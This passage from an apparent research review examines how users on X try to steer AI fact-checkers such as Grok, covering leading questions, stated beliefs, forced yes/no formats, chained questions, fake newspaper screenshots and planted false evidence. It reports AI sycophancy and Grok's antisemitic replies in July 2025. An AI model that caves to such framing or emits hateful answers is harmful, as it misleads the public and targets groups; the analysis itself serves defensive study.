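Parikh gives reasons to doubt that the models have learned to discount the asker's wishes. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. Replacing "right?" with "maybe?" also drew more agreement in nearly every model. The newest models seem to resist a particular phrasing while still following the user's preference. Neither cat name is correct, so the test measures agreement and not error, which limits what it shows about fact-checking.

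Parikh's results also show that the baseline depends on how the neutral question is worded. Models answered yes to "Is Luna the better choice?" 48% of the time, but 31% when the question also named the rival option and 71% when the user asked "Should I go with Luna?". The measured effect of "right?" was about -7 points with the first wording, -1 with the second and -17 with the third. A researcher who tests whether a tag question steers an assistant should therefore try more than one neutral wording.

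### Beliefs and borrowed authority

Telling an assistant what one thinks affects its answers much more strongly and consistently than adding "right?". Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, asked 14 open models about 42,000 factual questions with short, checkable answers. They asked the questions first alone and then with a correct or incorrect user opinion, using 21 wordings for the opinions. Every model did best when the user's opinion was correct and worst when it was wrong.

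The most damaging prompt presented the wrong answer as a belief that the user and the model shared: "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" It cut average accuracy from 57% to 28%. The next worst, "An expert in this area said the answer is X", lowered it by 16 points. But a model that replies "X" to the first prompt has arguably answered correctly, since the user has just told it what "we" think. Part of the 29-point fall may therefore come from a changed question, which the restated claims described earlier also had to guard against.

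It hardly mattered whether users called themselves experts, warned the model not to let them down or said they would be grading its reply. Accuracy varied by no more than 2 points among the versions of each. Hedging ("I am not very sure") weakened the effect of an opinion, and attributing the opinion to ChatGPT moved the models less than attributing it to a person or an article. This pattern fits better with models that treat a confident opinion or a reported expert as evidence, and give it far too much weight, than with models that mainly try to please, since threats and flattery should then have had more effect.

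Dubois and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, similarly found that sycophancy rose with the user's certainty in GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote 40 debatable questions and turned each into matching statements. Replies to questions showed almost no sycophancy. Replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher, and scores rose further when the user added "I believe" and further still with "I am convinced". Two language models scored the replies for flattery and agreement, so this study too measures tone more than wrong verdicts. The low scores for questions also need care, because the questions were neutral, such as "Do couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds?". Phrasing a prompt as a question gives no protection when the question takes the claim for granted.

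A claim can carry borrowed support even when the user offers no opinion. The restated claims in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, by De Lima, Liu and Yang, came in five styles. "Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas" became, for example, "It is widely acknowledged that Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas." The researchers measured how much probability a version of Llama 3.1 8B, which they had trained on such claims, gave to false claims being true:

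| Style of the false claim | Average probability that it is true |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 53% |
| Broad agreement ("it is widely acknowledged") | 62% |
| Emotional | 59% |
| Unnamed authority | 57% |
| Prestige | 50% |
| Sensational | 43% |

Appeals to general agreement made the model rate false claims as more believable, and sensational language made it rate them as less believable. These effects were modest, and the model's accuracy was only slightly better than guessing in every style. The choice of model mattered more. Before any training of this kind, Mistral-7B gave false claims a 79% chance of being true on average, while Qwen2.5-14B gave them 21%. The three researchers built the dataset to simulate people who misjudge information, so it is weak evidence of how an assistant would behave.

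### The most damaging wordings

Questions that presuppose a falsehood appear to mislead models the most. Minerva failed on them far more often than on any wording that asked for the fact openly, and they cut GPT-4o's rate of rejecting falsehoods from 64% to 38%. Confidently stated beliefs come next, and their effect is better documented because Seo and colleagues tested it on many more facts and models. Tag questions have the weakest effect, and on the newest models adding "right?" may even backfire.

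This ranking is tentative. None of these experiments tested all four wordings on the same models with the same facts, and the largest drop, 29 points for "we think", came from a stated belief. The strongest models in Parikh's panel answered questions of taste, while the tests on facts used older or smaller models. The models also answered from memory or from a case in the prompt, with no thread to read and no web search. A search could expose a false presupposition, but an assistant that searches for reasons the mayor cancelled the budget may mostly find posts that also assume she did.

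Presupposition has another advantage for someone who wants a particular answer in public. A reply that begins "The mayor cancelled the budget because..." presents the claim as true without giving an explicit verdict for critics to dispute. Rewriting the question before the model answers it can help, but it has a drawback, discussed with the other defences.

### Famous facts and obscure ones

Obscure facts seem easier to distort. Lachenmaier and colleagues sorted their loaded questions by how often each model had answered the matching direct questions correctly. When GPT-4o had got all six direct answers right, it rejected the falsehood in all three replies for 53% of the questions. When it had got at most one right, it accepted the falsehood all three times for 85% of them. In between, full acceptance was still the most common result, though a model that could detect its own uncertainty should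 have expressed it.

But the same figures show that knowing the answer only partly protects a model. GPT-4o failed to reject the falsehood every time on almost half of the questions where it had shown that it knew the answer. Minerva did not correct "London, capital of France", although the capital of France is a very well-known fact. Where a claim appears in the sentence can matter more than how well the model knows the fact.

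*Framing QA* provides evidence that models resist leading questions more reliably on some cases than on others. If wrong answers were randomly distributed, each of the nine models would be expected to answer every wrong-leaning version correctly in fewer than 2% of multiple-choice cases. The actual share was between 18% and 52%. Each model answered some cases correctly however Kim and colleagues worded the question, and repeatedly gave wrong answers on others.

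Seo and colleagues found that users' opinions swayed models more on biographies, the arts and sport, where the answer is usually a name. They also found that an opinion made the models more confident on difficult questions. Models may be harder to mislead about politically notorious subjects. GPT-4o tended to reject falsehoods about the far-right AfD even when its knowledge of the party's position was weak, which Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest may reflect how people argue about controversial parties.

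In a study of 120 people by De Lima and colleagues, the style of a false claim mattered only on topics that participants said they knew well. They also accepted false claims more often, and with more confidence, on those topics. Feeling familiar with a subject is therefore a poor safeguard against a steered reply.

An assistant on X often knows least about the newest events. When asked about something from this morning, it starts in the position GPT-4o was in when its knowledge was weakest. Its likely failure is to explain why the alleged event happened instead of saying that the claim cannot be settled yet.

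## Attempts to extract a verdict from Grok in public

The experiments on leading questions mostly ask a model one question at a time, in private. On X, other people read both the question and the reply. Some users who tag Grok already have a verdict in mind and want a reply they can show to others. They can sometimes get one without changing Grok's judgement.

### Writing for an audience

People who post on X manage a public identity, so they have reasons to argue for an audience as well as to settle the argument. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) make this point in *@GROKSET* about their dataset of 1.1 million posts from 182,707 threads involving Grok. In some of the threads that Mei and colleagues read, users treated the bot like a guest expert on a news programme, asking for its opinion apparently so that others would see it.

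Someone checking a rumour for themselves can use a long reply with several caveats, but someone arguing in public is better served by one sentence that fits in a screenshot or a headline. Landymore (2026), in *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi*, turned a Grok reply into a news story about the bot's owner. Unger (2026), in *Even Grok Admits That X Is Promoting Lies*, wrote about fake sexual-assault allegations against Sherrod Brown, a candidate for the US Senate. NewsGuard, a company that monitors misinformation, found that the deepfakes came from Russia, but the title cites Grok.

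When Grok criticises Musk or X, it is usually summarising what other people have already published. Much of the appeal of these replies is that they look like admissions, because Musk owns Grok. They do deserve a little more weight than the same criticism from a neutral source, because Finke and Casper found that xAI's models lean towards xAI.

A person who wants a particular quote can also keep asking until Grok gives it. If Grok's answers vary at random, and it calls a certain claim false 95% of the time and true 5% of the time, someone who asks 20 times in separate threads has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one "true". If 200 people ask once each, about ten will get it, and any of them can post the screenshot. Nobody has steered Grok, since the wording was neutral and the odds never changed. A flip rate corrected for this random variation would be zero, but the screenshot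 would still misrepresent Grok's usual verdict. The calculation assumes that the replies are independent, and on well-documented claims the chance of a wrong answer may be too small for repetition to help.

The failed attempts would stay on the user's profile unless the user deleted them. After 48 hours, Mei and colleagues could no longer retrieve 15% of Grok's replies. Spot checks suggested that in most of these cases the user's request had disappeared too. People delete posts for many reasons, so this figure does not show how often users did so because they disliked the verdict.

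Most users don't seem to ask Grok repeatedly. Bobek and colleagues found that 76.8% of the users in their sample had called on it only once. Mei and colleagues' sample included 636 accounts with more than three requests, one of which had made 123. Both samples contain only a fraction of all requests, so they understate how often people ask again.

### How common it is to ask Grok to take a side

Three groups of researchers have counted requests that look like part of an argument. Their categories differ a good deal:

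| Study | Requests covered | Category | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues | 41,735 exchanges in English, August to November 2025 | Support for the user's own argument | 18.9% |
| Mei and colleagues | The same exchanges | Debate with Grok | 13.5% |
| Bobek and colleagues | 169,137 exchanges in many languages, March to May 2025 | Debate | 12.5% |
| Wack and Warren | Requests containing phrases such as "is this true", January and February 2026 | Rhetorical, or containing no question | 24.4% |

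Mei and colleagues had a Gemini model sort the exchanges. Its instructions defined the first category as users asking Grok to endorse their statements, with "Am I right?" and "Tell them this is wrong" as examples. The second covered users who challenged Grok's reasoning or answers. An exchange could belong to both categories, so adding their shares would count some exchanges twice.

They also assigned Grok one role in each exchange. Grok was an "advocate", asked to back the user, in 19.4% of exchanges, an "adversary", arguing against the user, in 12.2%, and a "truth arbiter", asked to settle a disputed matter, in 11.2%. Together these roles made up 42.8% of exchanges. The advocate role was most common, at about 31%, among users whose profiles centred on political identity or on patriotism and conservatism. Requests for support also became more frequent deeper in a thread, where people were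 already arguing.

The 12.5% from Bobek and colleagues doesn't confirm the 13.5%, because the two categories have little in common. Bobek and colleagues describe theirs as covering users who challenge views or look for supporting arguments, yet their examples include "What do you think about this?" and a question about whether Messi or Ronaldo is the best footballer. Many of these users probably wanted an opinion and weren't arguing with anyone. The study also gave each prompt only one label, so a user who wrote "is this true?" to embarrass an opponent would most likely have counted under verification.

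Wack and Warren tried to find users of that kind. They gave a Claude model the questioned post and the request, without Grok's answer, and asked whether the request was sincere. This is hard to judge because the requests are so bare that the model has to infer sarcasm from how the question fits the post. They classed 24.4% of requests as insincere, much more than the 9.9% of prompts that Bobek and colleagues classed as humour, and used the classification only to check their main results. Among posts that Grok called either true or false, the share it called true rose from 51.4% to 53.2% when they left out the insincere requests. Their search phrases would have missed most people who wrote "am I right?" or demanded a yes or no.

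Migliarini and colleagues report that users frequently call on Grok as an "authoritative arbiter" in polarising debates. Their evidence is a reading of example threads and a map of 1,112 topic clusters, the ten largest of which include Nigerian politics, the war in Ukraine and vaccine safety. This shows what people discuss when they tag Grok, but not how often they want a ruling, since a user in a thread about Nigerian politics may only be asking for an election date. The 11.2% from Mei and colleagues is better evidence of how often they do.

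These figures record what users appeared to want, not whether they succeeded in steering Grok. None of the three groups measured whether Grok agreed, or whether it would have given the same answer to a neutral question. Many people who ask "am I right?" are right, so agreement alone would not show that the prompt steered Grok.

The closest thing to evidence on whether these attempts succeed comes from Mei and colleagues, who read 1,002 of the exchanges closely and saw little sycophancy. Grok frequently defended its answers, with phrases such as "I stand by the facts". This is an impression from reading, and they report no rate. It also describes an older model, since their data end on the date of the model card for Grok 4.1. Grok 4.1 followed misleading hints more often than Grok 4 did.

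### Seeking agreement in a quarrel

Users who want Grok on their side often begin with "isn't it the case that" or "am I not right that", but this phrasing is a weak way to lead a model. Mei and colleagues saw some users give Grok a linked article to review so that it could support them better, while others quoted one of Grok's earlier posts without calling on it again. Quoting an old post avoids the risk that Grok will answer a new request differently.

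The user can also choose the terms of the comparison. In an exchange that Migliarini and colleagues reproduce, someone asked Grok which of the Nigerian politicians Bola Tinubu, Peter Obi and Atiku Abubakar a voter should choose based only on competence, capacity and credibility. Grok gave Obi "a narrow edge". Another user then wrote that anyone who couldn't appreciate this was an enemy of the nation.

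A question about experience in federal office might have favoured someone else on the same facts. Such questions have no correct answer, so a flip rate cannot measure how the choice of criteria affected Grok's answer. The next user ignored the hedge in Grok's reply and treated a narrow preference as a test of loyalty.

Mei and colleagues describe users asking Grok to reproach someone for hate speech or other toxic behaviour, and Grok typically complied. The reproach may have been deserved, but the user had already judged the other person and wanted the criticism to come from a source that seemed impartial.

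### Forced answer formats

Users can also get a quotable reply by adding "yes or no" or "one word only" to the question. The reply then leaves out the reasons and sources, and an assistant that must say yes or no cannot call a claim mixed or say that the evidence doesn't settle it. Grok gave a mixed verdict on 20% of the posts in Wack and Warren's data. Under a strict version of that rule, it would have had to answer yes or no on each of those posts or ignore the rule.

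Suppose a post says that the mayor has slashed the flood-defence budget, when she cut it by 2% after two years of large increases. An ordinary reply could mention both the cut and the earlier increases. A reply limited to "yes" or "no" has to treat the misleading claim as true or false, so it either supports the post or denies a real cut.

A short format does no harm when the question is neutral and has a definite answer, such as whether an airport is open. It can even help by keeping the assistant from evading the question with vague language.

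The one-word format does the most damage when the question contains a false assumption, because the correct response is to reject the question, which usually takes a sentence. According to The Intercept (2025), someone asked Grok 4 in July 2025 to name, in one word, the group chiefly behind the surge in migration to Western countries, and it replied "Jews". The Daily Dot collected similar exchanges, including one in which Grok gave the same answer when asked which race owns and controls US politicians. Both questions assume that a single group is to blame.

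The one-word format did not dictate those answers, since Grok could have replied "None". Grok was also giving antisemitic replies that month to questions with no such limit. When one user asked which 20th-century leader could best deal with "this problem", Grok named Adolf Hitler. The Forward reports that Grok answered the same question with Nelson Mandela on the Wednesday morning, after its account had announced that it was removing inappropriate posts. Two replies are too few to rule out chance, but such a complete reversal suggests that xAI's settings were a large part of the cause. Isolating the effect of the format would have required asking the migration question many times on the same day, with and without the one-word limit.

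People objected to demands for one-word answers from Grok before X users could tag the bot. Birdwatch Archive (2025), a site that preserves Community Notes, has a note from January 2025 about a post built on one such answer. Its writer argued that the one-word limit kept Grok from replying properly and that an answer without context misrepresented the model's reasoning. The second problem is more serious in public, because a screenshot can show the answer without the prompt that demanded it. xAI's instructions now include a rule for restrictive formats.

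### Chained questions

A user can also leave readers to reach a verdict instead of asking Grok for one. In one exchange that Mei and colleagues describe, a user asked Grok to explain the saying "birds of a feather flock together", then asked why it was relevant to the people mentioned in the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein's birthday book, a collection of messages to him from friends and associates.

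The first question is harmless, and anyone could answer it with a dictionary. The second assumes the saying is relevant and asks only why, so a direct answer has to connect the people in the book with Epstein's character. The user implies, but never states, that they resembled him or shared in his crimes. If the user had asked directly whether a named person took part in the crimes, Grok would have had to look for evidence about that person. Mei and colleagues don't quote posts, to protect users' privacy, so the wording of Grok's replies is unknown.

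A series of accurate answers can have the same effect. Another user repeatedly asked Grok for the names of anti-vaccine campaigners who had died of COVID-19, ten at a time. Even if every name was correct, readers can't judge the risk from the list without knowing how many such campaigners there were and how many comparable vaccinated people died. Forty deaths would be alarming among a thousand people but not among a million. The reasoning is flawed even though it implicitly favours vaccination, which public health agencies also support.

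Migliarini and colleagues reproduce an exchange from the opposite side of the same subject. A user asked about the side effects of thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative used in some vaccines. Grok replied that they were usually mild, but added that some studies suggested thimerosal's toxicity might increase when combined with methylmercury, a different compound. The user asked whether people have methylmercury in their bodies, and Grok said they can, mainly from eating fish. The user then asked whether the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which Grok had cited for the claim that side effects were usually mild, was a reliable source. Grok called the CDC's record strong but "not flawless".

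Someone reading the thread quickly could conclude that the preservative is dangerous to almost everyone and that the agency denying this cannot be trusted, although Grok said neither. Grok also never had to consider how much methylmercury people carry or how much thimerosal a vaccine contains, because the user didn't ask. It is unclear from the thread whether the user was trying to steer Grok or was worried and following up on each answer.

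Good interviewers also chain questions. Elsewhere in *@GROKSET*, a user asks Grok why Musk supports the Turkish government by silencing the opposition. Grok replies that Musk is not directly supporting it, but that X blocked 126 accounts in February 2025 to comply with legal demands. Two questions later, the user points out that X itself has suggested such restrictions may be politically motivated, and asks why it enforces them. Grok says that X complies to avoid a ban and that this suits President Erdoğan's aim of censorship. The user began with a loaded question but got a more critical answer by pressing on a real inconsistency, which is a legitimate way to change a verdict.

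The two kinds of chain differ in whether the conclusion follows from the answers. One way to check is to ask the assistant directly about the implied claim, in neutral wording and in a new thread. If the assistant rejects the claim there, the chain created an impression that the assistant's verdict does not support. The flip rate does not count these cases, because the assistant gave no verdict on the claim in the original thread.

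### Fake New York Post headlines

In September 2026, an X account in the name of a Rabbi Jeff began attracting attention for posting images that looked like screenshots of New York Post articles and tagging Grok underneath. The newspaper had published none of these articles. The account's profile carries a parody label and says the rabbi is fictional, but many of the images have no watermark, so someone who sees a copy elsewhere gets no warning. According to *Fake New York Post Headlines From Parody Rabbi Account* (2026), an article by the US fact-checking site Lead Stories, the caption often contradicts the fake headline, as if the rabbi were exposing false reporting, and ends with a demand such as "@grok yes/no".

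In one post from 24 September, a user shared a headline about swastikas that had driven a Jewish student out of her dormitory. The user's caption said the student had been caught staging the attack herself, and the user asked Grok for a yes or no. Lead Stories' *New York Post Did NOT Publish Article About Jewish Student's Dorm Door* (2026) traced the picture of the door to vandalism at a synagogue in Tucson, Arizona, in 2021.

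The post contains two contradictory stories, both false. Answering "yes" would confirm that a Jewish student faked an antisemitic attack. "No" is the literally correct answer to the caption, but many readers would take it to mean that the attack happened as the headline described. The only good answer is that the article doesn't exist, which the requested format doesn't allow.

Grok didn't keep to the format. According to Lead Stories, it first described a real but unrelated incident and then said that the screenshot was fabricated. The verdict was right, and the bait failed in its main purpose. However, anyone who stopped reading halfway would have read only about a real incident that seemed to support the picture. One reply is also weak evidence of how the bot handled the rest of the posts.

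Two days later the account posted an image with a headline about a man who "rewrote Australia's rules on abortion, gay sex and marijuana". This time the caption asked Grok to start with the man's religious background. The photograph came from a 2022 Sydney Morning Herald article about Moss Cass, a former Australian minister. Lead Stories calls the method the "@Grok-Is-This-Jew?" trick. The request contains no claim to check. The poster apparently wants the bot's first line to mention that someone is Jewish, in a reply about a subject the poster expects readers to resent.

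Grok could state Cass's religion correctly, in the place requested, and still complete the insinuation. Its answer to a neutral question about his career would probably mention his religion late or not at all. A test that scores verdicts as true or false would not detect this difference in emphasis. The request is therefore an attempt to extract a useful sentence, not steering in the strict sense.

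A third post, also from 26 September, again used the yes-or-no form. Its headline said that ISIS terrorists had slashed a Jewish teacher, while the caption said the teacher had faked the attack. The photograph of a man in a hospital bed came from a 2016 magazine article about kidney donation. The repetition suggests that the poster had found a formula that could work whichever way Grok answered.

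### Arguing about the 2020 election

The most direct tactic is to argue with Grok until it concedes. Mei and colleagues found three situations in which users treated the bot as an opponent. In some threads, Grok's answer had supported one user, and the others argued with it. In others, a user was trying to correct a mistake, often one caused by missing information about a recent event, and Grok sometimes searched for newer information in response. Less often, users wanted a civil debate.

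Mei and colleagues report that Grok apologised and changed its view when it recognised an error, such as relying on a source it now considered biased. But a complaint about a source is a weaker reason to change a verdict than evidence about the claim, and the researchers don't say which of these changes made the answer more accurate.

The clearest recent example of a public argument is a July 2026 exchange between Grok and David J. Freeman, described in Raw Story's *MAGA pundit implodes debating Grok about Trump* (2026). Freeman is a conservative commentator who posts on X as Gunther Eagleman and has more than 1.5 million followers there. He wanted Grok to accept that the 2020 US presidential election was stolen. He began the argument during a televised speech in which President Trump presented declassified documents and accused China of stealing 220 million American voter files.

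Grok replied that it had seen the speech and still based its answer on the official record: the states had certified the results, Congress had affirmed them and the courts had largely rejected the challenges. Freeman then said that the election was stolen, and Grok repeated its verdict and gave much the same reasons. His message offered no new evidence, so changing the verdict would have been sycophantic.

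The new documents in the speech did not bear on the point in dispute, because stolen voter files would not show that anyone had altered the count. Critics also noted that much of the data was already public. Trump did not repeat in the speech his claim that he had won. Grok could therefore keep its position without ignoring any evidence.

Freeman next asked whether Mike Pence, Trump's vice-president in 2020, had helped to cover up the stolen election. This was his most cleverly built question, whether or not he planned it, because it took the theft for granted, as the most damaging leading questions do. Grok first answered that Pence "did not help cover up a stolen 2020 election", which on its own denies the cover-up but does not deny the theft. In the next sentence, Grok added that more than 60 court cases, along with recounts and audits, had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome.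 A screenshot of the first sentence alone could still have served Freeman's side. When he called Pence a traitor, Grok rejected that too.

This account has a single source, a progressive news site that was plainly pleased with the outcome. If its quotations are complete, Grok kept the same verdict despite a public figure's appeal to new material, a bare assertion, a question with a built-in assumption and an insult. That is a good result, but the subject was one of the easiest, since few political claims have such a long record of court rulings and official reviews.

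News coverage also gives a distorted picture of how these arguments end. Journalists report on a famous commentator losing to a chatbot, or a chatbot praising Hitler, but not on an ordinary user who gets Grok to agree with a doubtful claim about a local crime. Neither press reports nor counts of requests show how often that happens.

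## False context supplied with a claim

Arguing with Grok without offering anything new gives it no reason to change its verdict. Another tactic is to plant context, which means putting false or misleading material where the assistant will read it as evidence.

A leading question can presuppose that the mayor cancelled the flood-defence budget, but a forged council minute recording the decision also gives the assistant apparent evidence for it. The minute works only if the assistant weighs it as it would a real one, whereas some webpages contain hidden text that orders the assistant to answer "true". The survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) treats attacks on evidence as a separate class of threat, which includes fabricated documents, tricks that push a false page up the search results, and "jamming" documents that make it harder for an assistant to find or use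 the true ones.

Planted context is awkward to defend against, because an assistant that ignored everything people showed it would be useless on this morning's news.

### Four ways in

The most obvious way to supply false context is to include it in the question. A user can paste in an invented quotation or attach a doctored screenshot, as the parody account did with its fake New York Post headlines. The person asking usually knows where the material came from, and everyone else in the thread can at least see it.

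Earlier posts in the thread can also reach the model, and the person asking may not have written any of them. If ten accounts have replied that a friend at the council confirms the cut, someone who asks "@grok is this true?" in good faith may bring all ten replies into the context.

Assistants also read fields that few people notice or would think to check, such as the small line that can appear under a video on X to name its source.

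Provisional material can mislead without anyone intending to deceive. Early casualty figures and draft corrections often come with a label such as "unconfirmed". If the assistant loses or ignores the label, it treats the material as established.

### What the model learned and what it is shown

When text in the context contradicts what a model learned in training, the model should not always favor one over the other. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives an example from football. Argentina were the men's world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before that final should believe a report of the result, but the same willingness to believe reports can lead it to accept a false one.

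Researchers tested 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters on prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. What is the capital of Poland?" Larger models tended to stick to what they had learned, though model families differed a great deal. Replacing the false sentence with a fluent passage of roughly 90 words made every model more likely to give the false answer, by a median of 19 percentage points. The form of the question could matter even more. When the researchers replaced the question with the opening "Of course, the capital of Poland is", one model's reliance on its memory changed by 95 points. A model's resistance to false text therefore depends on the prompt, and one test cannot measure it.

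Commercial assistants can readily adopt what they are shown. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence, such as the wrong director's name, before each of 450 factual questions, mostly about films and other creative works. In a second version, the model answered the question and then saw the false sentence, introduced as a new source that disagreed. In a third, with 100 of the questions, the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

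| Model | False sentence, then question | After the model had given its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

These figures don't measure how often a document turned a right answer into a wrong one, because without any document the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly. A sentence followed by a question also looks like a reading exercise, in which the answer is supposed to come from the text. The last column supports that interpretation for Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, which nearly always went back to their own answers when the prompt asked for them. Asking a model "is this true?" is a different task from asking it to answer from the text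 or to give its own answer.

The models were somewhat less likely to adopt the false answer when the subject was well known. In the second version, Claude adopted it for 95% of the most obscure third of the subjects and 72% of the best-known third, and GPT-5.5's rates were similar. Even for the best-known subjects, one sentence from an unnamed source was usually enough for the models to adopt the false answer.

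In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) took claims from existing fact-checking collections, including PolitiFact and Snopes, and asked each model for a verdict several times without evidence. If all the verdicts agreed, they counted the model as confident. They then showed it either the genuine evidence or a false version, in which GPT-4o had swapped key names or rewritten the passage to contradict the original.

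| Model | Kept a confident right verdict despite false evidence | Corrected a confident wrong verdict after genuine evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B | 72% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 44% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 30% |
| Phi-4 | 49% | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 25% |
| Llama3-8B | 30% | 31% |

The first column implies flip rates of 28% to 70%. Random variation probably explains little of this, because the researchers counted only verdicts that stayed the same over repeated runs. Mistral's good score means less than it seems, since the model was confident and right on only about 5% of the claims.

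For most of these models, false evidence overturned right verdicts more often than genuine evidence overturned wrong ones. False evidence overturned 60% of GPT-4o-mini's right verdicts, while genuine evidence overturned 25% of its wrong ones. This may be because GPT-4o wrote the false passages to contradict the truth directly, while genuine evidence can be indirect. Accuracy without evidence also poorly predicted accuracy with false evidence. Qwen3-32B fell from 88% to 45% when it saw false evidence, ending slightly below DeepSeek-V3, which had started at 64%.

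Sun and colleagues also tested true claims about events in 2024 and 2025, after the models' training. Llama3-8B accepted accurate evidence for about 97% of the claims it had first got wrong, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for only about 26%. This part of the experiment included no false evidence, but a model as accepting as Llama3-8B would presumably accept false reports too, while one as cautious as Gemini would reject a lot of real news.

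### How far one document should move a verdict

Bayes' rule gives a standard for judging whether supplied context has changed a model's estimate too much. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 10%, meaning that one in ten claims of its kind is true, and a user provides a document supporting it. Such documents exist for 20% of true claims and, through honest error, for 1% of false ones, so the document is 20 times as likely to exist if the claim is true.

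Of 1,000 such claims, 100 are true, and 20 of those have a document. The other 900 are false, and 9 of those have a document. Of the 29 claims with a document, 20 are true, so the assistant should now give the claim a 69% probability of being true.

Next, suppose that people also fake such documents, and that the fakes add 10 percentage points to both rates:

| | No fakes | With fakes |
|---|---|---|
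| Document exists if the claim is true | 20% | 30% |
| Document exists if the claim is false | 1% | 11% |
| Ratio between the two | 20 | 2.7 |
| True claims with a document, per 1,000 claims | 20 | 30 |
| False claims with a document, per 1,000 claims | 9 | 99 |
| Probability of the claim given the document | 69% | 23% |

The document more than doubles the claim's probability, but the claim is still probably false. A model that ignores the chance of planting will estimate 69% instead of the correct 23%, and may well give the verdict "true". Even 23% is too high if true claims attract fewer fakes than false ones, as the example assumes they don't. Someone with a true claim has less need to forge support for it. If fakes appeared only for false claims, 20 true claims and 99 false ones would have a document, and the probability would be 17%.

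A model's prior confidence matters as much as the document it is given. If a model assigns 99% probability to its answer about who directed a film, a contradicting source should lower that to 50% only if the source is 99 times likelier to exist when the model is wrong than when it is right. A single unsourced sentence is much weaker evidence than that, so the models that accepted one about the best-known films gave it far too much weight, unless they were treating the task as reading comprehension.

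Language models don't reliably make this calculation. *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a paper on automated scientific research, describes a test in which GPT-4o first gave a 96% probability to the statement that health strongly predicts lifespan. After reading 25 facts in support and 25 against, it gave 51%, or about even odds. The paper's explicit Bayesian calculation gave 74%, and in the simpler calculation above, exactly balanced evidence would leave the 96% unchanged. By either method, GPT-4o lowered its estimate too much, though this is one example from an older model.

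*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that models with more parameters followed Bayes' rule more closely, so size seems to help. But *From Prompts to Posteriors* (October 2026) found that models still generally violate the rule when they update on material in the context, although it is more optimistic about models with suitable tools. Better arithmetic would not be enough, because the 69% and the 23% both follow correctly from Bayes' rule and differ only in whether the calculation includes the fakes. An assistant also needs a realistic idea of how often people plant this kind of material, which on X will vary with the subject and the hour.

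### Polish, prominence and repetition

Careful readers often judge a document by its flaws, but this works only when the faker was careless. *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested more carefully faked evidence. GPT-4.1 turned genuine news articles into false claims and drafted evidence for them, then reviewed the drafts and rewrote anything that conflicted with common knowledge. Six models, one of them tested with reasoning switched on and off, rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe).

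For claims that distorted the original article only subtly, GPT-5's average rating was 1.94 with no evidence and 1.72 with first drafts of fabricated evidence. After three rounds of rewriting, the average rose to 3.91, crossing the midpoint from disbelief to belief. That matters more than the 93% average rise Wan and colleagues report across models, because a percentage means little on a scale that starts at 1. Even one polished piece of evidence raised GPT-5's rating by 85%.

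Reasoning made matters worse, with Qwen-turbo averaging 4.05 on the same claims with reasoning and 3.36 without it. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models build on the premises they receive and favor ones that are consistent with each other. GPT-4.1 had rewritten the fake evidence until it was consistent. People might have done no better, since the experts who rated the evidence judged 89.5% of it credible. The models also could not look anything up.

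Models that can use a search engine can still be misled by a single false article. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, built four small imitations of the internet, with 15,476 articles about invented people and events, so that no model could answer from memory. They asked 587 questions and let the models search and read without limit. In half of the runs, they put one false article at the top of the first set of results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although true articles were still available, usually including several that supported the correct answer. The models rarely searched further when sources disagreed, and they remained highly confident in their wrong answers.

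Shah and Ozgur gave their imaginary attacker the top result, which a real attacker would have to earn or buy. All six models also came from OpenAI and date from 2025 or earlier. The invented worlds still imitate breaking news fairly well, because an assistant's training doesn't cover what happened an hour ago.

Naming a source makes false material more persuasive, and so does repeating it. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people and places and varied the source of each. The models generally preferred government bodies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users, and they preferred accounts with more followers. This order is sensible, but every newspaper and agency was made up, and the models still trusted information from a named source more than information from none. Someone planting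 false context can therefore make it more persuasive by attributing it to a plausible invented source.

Repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse the models' preference. In the Bayesian example, a second document of the same quality would raise the probability from 23% to about 45% if it were independent of the first, but a copy of the first should not raise it at all. Ten replies that repeat one rumour are copies, so an assistant that treats them as independent evidence will err in the direction the person who started the rumour wants.

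### The thread as a guide to tone

The antisemitic replies that Grok posted in July 2025 show that earlier posts can influence a reply even when the model does not treat them as evidence. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI changed code that feeds the public bot. The change brought back old instructions, which stayed in force for 16 hours until the company disabled the bot.

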